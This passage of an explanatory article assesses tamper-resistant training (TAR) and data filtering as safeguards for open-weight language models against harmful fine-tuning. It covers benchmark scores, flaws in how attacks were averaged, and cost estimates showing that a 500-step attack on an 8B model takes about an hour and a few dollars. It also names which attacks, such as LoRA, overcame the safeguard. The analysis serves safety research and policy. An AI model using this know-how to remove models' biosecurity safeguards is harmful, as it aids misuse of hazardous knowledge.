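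TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Dahlgren and Muhamed used as the undefended baseline, scored 0.316. TAR scored low because its capability averaged 0.144 over the attack. Its safety averaged 0.917, close to the maximum.

The safety score of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, although guessing among four options would give 25%. It also did worse than guessing on the capability tests. It probably often failed to produce a valid answer, which the scoring counted as an error. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, and the product, about 0.19, would rank it above TAR.

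The low rank therefore doesn't show that the attacks restored dangerous knowledge, and they evidently didn't. This is consistent with the claim that TAR resists fine-tuning for 500 steps. The attacks were also mild. They used eight examples per batch, or 4,000 in total, about as many as one of TAR's simulated attacks. They updated every weight, at a learning rate that TAR had trained the model to resist.

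The tamper resistance integral heavily penalises a model for collapsing under attack, an outcome Tamirisa and colleagues consider acceptable. It also reflects the TAR model's poor capabilities before any attack, which matter when deciding whether to release a model. A single number can't separate these two kinds of damage, so it would be better to report safety, capability before the attack and capability afterwards separately.

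### Designing better tests

An average over attacks depends on which attacks the researchers include. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the original 28 biosecurity attacks used the same text with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Suppose LoRA raises forget accuracy to 65% and every other attack leaves it at 25%. With two LoRA attacks out of 28, the average is about 28%. If half the attacks used LoRA, the average would be 45% for the same defence. Reporting the result of the strongest attack of each kind avoids this problem.

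Testing a defence also requires understanding how it works, not just running more attacks. Qi and colleagues chose the 100-step increase in the learning rate because they had seen the early spike in the attacker's loss. Security researchers call an attack designed to defeat a particular defence an adaptive attack. Computer-vision researchers spent a decade publishing defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others broke many of them with slightly changed attacks. Qi and colleagues worry that the same will happen with safeguards for open-weight models.

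Automated search is a useful complement. With 40 configurations for each of nine attacks, Hossain and colleagues could run up to 360 trials on a single model, far more than most researchers would set up by hand. A search can find good settings even if no one understands the defence, but only among the options its designers included. It also takes a lot of compute for large models, on which they ran fewer trials and only one or two kinds of attack.

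Training and test data are hard to keep apart, and TAR's creators missed both faults despite taking care. Running the attacks with independently written software is a good way to catch such faults, since a second program is unlikely to contain the same ones. Because the TAR team had published its code and models, outsiders were able to find the problems within months.

Other defences have also done worse in later tests than first claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a survey by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report that their own defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones hold for several hundred.

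Researchers could reduce this gap by making narrower claims. Qi and colleagues compare this to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for TAR's biosecurity model might cover 500 steps of full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. It would exclude LoRA and much lower learning rates.

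It can be enough for a safe to resist a burglar for fifteen minutes, because an alarm or a guard may interrupt the burglar. But nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, and that person can use any tools and start again after every failure.

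## How large a barrier hundreds of fine-tuning steps are

A 500-step attack on an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly an hour on one data-centre GPU, so computing costs will deter hardly anyone who knows how to run the attack. If TAR makes misuse harder, that is mainly because attacks on it can fail and take some skill to get right.

### What an attack costs

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack needs, because the compute per step depends on batch size, example length and model size. This estimate is for a standard TAR test attack that updates every weight.

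| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 500 | Length of the test attacks |
| Examples per step | 64 | Usual batch size in the test attacks |
| Tokens per example | 256 | Limit that Tamirisa and colleagues set for two of their biology datasets, assumed here for all text |
| Weights | 8 billion | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Operations per weight per token | 6 | Usual rule of thumb: 2 to run the model and 4 to compute the gradient |
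| Operations per second | 125 trillion | 40% of the A100 processor's rated speed of 312 trillion |

The attacker processes 500 × 64 × 256 ≈ 8.2 million tokens, which takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At the assumed speed, that is about 52 minutes.

The 40% may be optimistic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 6.9-billion-parameter models on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two H200 processors. By the same rule of thumb, they got only about a tenth of the processors' rated speed. At a tenth of its rated speed, an A100 would need 3.5 hours for the TAR attack, or 28 hours if the examples were also 2,048 tokens long, as theirs were, which is eight times the length assumed here. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the attack would cost between about $2 and $60 across these estimates.

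Full fine-tuning with AdamW needs about 96 gigabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and running averages, which exceeds the 80 gigabytes on a single A100. An attacker would have to split the work across two GPUs or use a memory-saving method. Low-rank adaptation is one such method, and it was also the most effective attack on the biosecurity safeguard.

The next table compares the attack with the defender's work and with the model's original training, for which Meta used about 15 trillion tokens.

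| Work | Tokens | Equivalent number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One 500-step attack | 8.2 million | 1 |
| TAR's 48,000 inner-loop steps | 786 million | 96 |
| Pre-training Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1.8 million |

Even 1% of the pre-training compute is enough to run about 18,000 attacks, so TAR's threat model includes many feasible attacks that are far outside the range tested.

TAR does make an attack take longer. The same kind of attack overcame the unlearning method LLMU in fewer than 20 steps, or about two minutes at the speed assumed above. An hour is at least 25 times as long, but it is still a very small barrier.

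### What the estimate leaves out

An attacker may need several attempts, since results vary with the settings and the data order. Running each of TAR's 26 biosecurity test attacks with three seeds would take about 70 hours on one A100, or $140 at the same rental price. Eight of those attacks restored much of the lost accuracy, so even an attacker who didn't know which ones work would probably succeed within that budget.

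Suitable text for fine-tuning could cost an attacker far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues think that high-quality data may become the main bottleneck for attackers. They point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that hazardous text would probably be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. They acknowledge that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack.

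Getting the right data is much less of an obstacle to attacking a TAR-trained model, since most of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights and even harmless biology text can restore it. An attacker who wants to teach the model something it never knew would still need the right data, but that is equally true of an unprotected model.

The expertise an attack requires is harder to estimate. A beginner might give up after the first attempt ruins the model. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and skill to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little cost. Attackers can also learn from published research which settings have worked. The skill barrier is therefore probably highest just after a new defence comes out, and falls as people study it.

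The estimate also doesn't account for how good the attacker's final model is. The public biosecurity model often wrote nonsense even before an attack, so an attacker might also have to repair its general abilities. Most would download another model instead, since the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lacks TAR, is still available. A safeguard can seriously hinder attackers only if no unprotected model of similar ability is available.

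The compute needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights used, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about eight hours for the same 500 steps at the speed assumed above. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR only on an 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a larger one would withstand more steps or fewer.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology by filtering the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

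Their filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. The strict version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. A lighter version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion it discarded only the flagged documents that a small language model classified as hazardous.

| Training text | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
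|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Lighter filter | 41.2% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Strict filtering reduced general ability much less than TAR did. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points, while TAR's biosecurity safeguard lowered retain accuracy by 12.6 points. The lighter filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test and may be due to chance.

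Some WMDP questions give away their answers, so the filtered models can get high biosecurity scores even if they lack the knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer on its own, the strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, about the level of guessing, and the unfiltered one scored 36.3%.

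They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the research papers behind the WMDP questions, using both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation. The filtered models substantially resisted these attacks for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise their biosecurity scores. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing knowledge explains this durability, because the filtered model's advantage could disappear in their own attacks. Those attacks lasted only 293 updates, and the researchers limit their conclusion to those runs.

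The ratio of 10,000 steps to TAR's 500 doesn't measure how much better filtering is, because the two experiments used different step sizes and different models. Each step in the filtering experiment processed 32,768 tokens, twice as many as a standard TAR test step, and the whole attack was about 37 times larger in tokens. TAR started from a chat model that answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, while the unfiltered model in the filtering experiment answered 52.8% correctly and had no separate chat training.

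Nobody has directly compared TAR with data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate, and earlier studies had found that it had limited resistance to fine-tuning and damaged the model. Their claim that filtering beats existing methods by more than an order of magnitude is based on comparisons with other defences, one of which they describe as algorithmically similar to TAR.

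TAR edits a finished model, so a developer can apply it to one that already has the hazardous knowledge, whereas filtering requires training from scratch. That training took about 15,600 processor-hours for each of these fairly weak models. If a developer already plans to train a new model, though, the filter adds less than 1% to the compute. In these experiments, the version of the filter that used more compute took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly seven times as many as TAR's inner loop.

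With filtering, the attacker also has to teach the model the knowledge rather than recover it, so the data bottleneck is a much better argument for filtering than for TAR.

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone supplies with the question. It also seems less suited to preventing behaviour such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to behave badly. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter probably matter a lot.

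### Whether a modest barrier is worth having

Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance increases the resources needed to begin misusing a model, and they present it as a supplement to other protections. On this view, a safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't stop a well-equipped laboratory, because it can discourage people who lack patience or skill and may give a developer or government time to prepare other defences.

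They also argue that developers might be liable if criminals can easily adapt their models, because developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It is unclear whether a court would count a safeguard that fails after an hour of fine-tuning as a reasonable precaution.

The opposing view is that an attack costs very little and that a released model remains exposed permanently. Casper and colleagues write that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost "tens of dollars". Their time estimate looks too low, since O'Brien and colleagues needed 17 hours for their longest attacks, but the price is about right. Tamirisa and colleagues concede that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance. Computing will probably keep getting cheaper, while the safeguard in a released model stays the same.

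The disagreement depends largely on whether each attacker has to overcome the barrier separately. People often share modified models, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already had their safeguards deliberately removed by fine-tuning. Less capable attackers can use these shared models, which greatly weakens the argument that the barrier deters them.

Combining safeguards is more promising, though their benefits don't simply add up. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The combination resisted some attacks that got past one defence alone. But none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents containing the answers. They did not test filtering with TAR.

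Overall, the sceptics have the better argument about determined attackers, who can overcome TAR's barrier too easily for a developer to rely on it when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release. Using TAR as one safeguard among several is more reasonable, provided the model stays useful, though the public biosecurity model did not.

Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious in their August 2026 review. They say it is not yet clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse, and that training applied after pre-training may have fundamental limits. They still see room for progress, for example by training against a wider range of attacks or starting tamper-resistance training during pre-training. This caution is not limited to TAR's critics, since the review's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who helped supervise the TAR project,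 as well as Peter Henderson, who took part in the outside tests of it.

### Adoption

There is no public evidence that any developer has shipped a product model trained with TAR. The known TAR models were built for research, mostly by Tamirisa and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language and multimodal models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistance training, though developers may have used it without reporting it. Six described some selection of training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, against harmful fine-tuning.

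Developers have little reason to adopt TAR in its current form. Casper and colleagues note that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, since the research is risky and any protection will be partial. TAR would also lower a model's scores on the benchmarks developers compete on. Data filtering avoids most of that loss, which may be one reason more developers report using some form of it.
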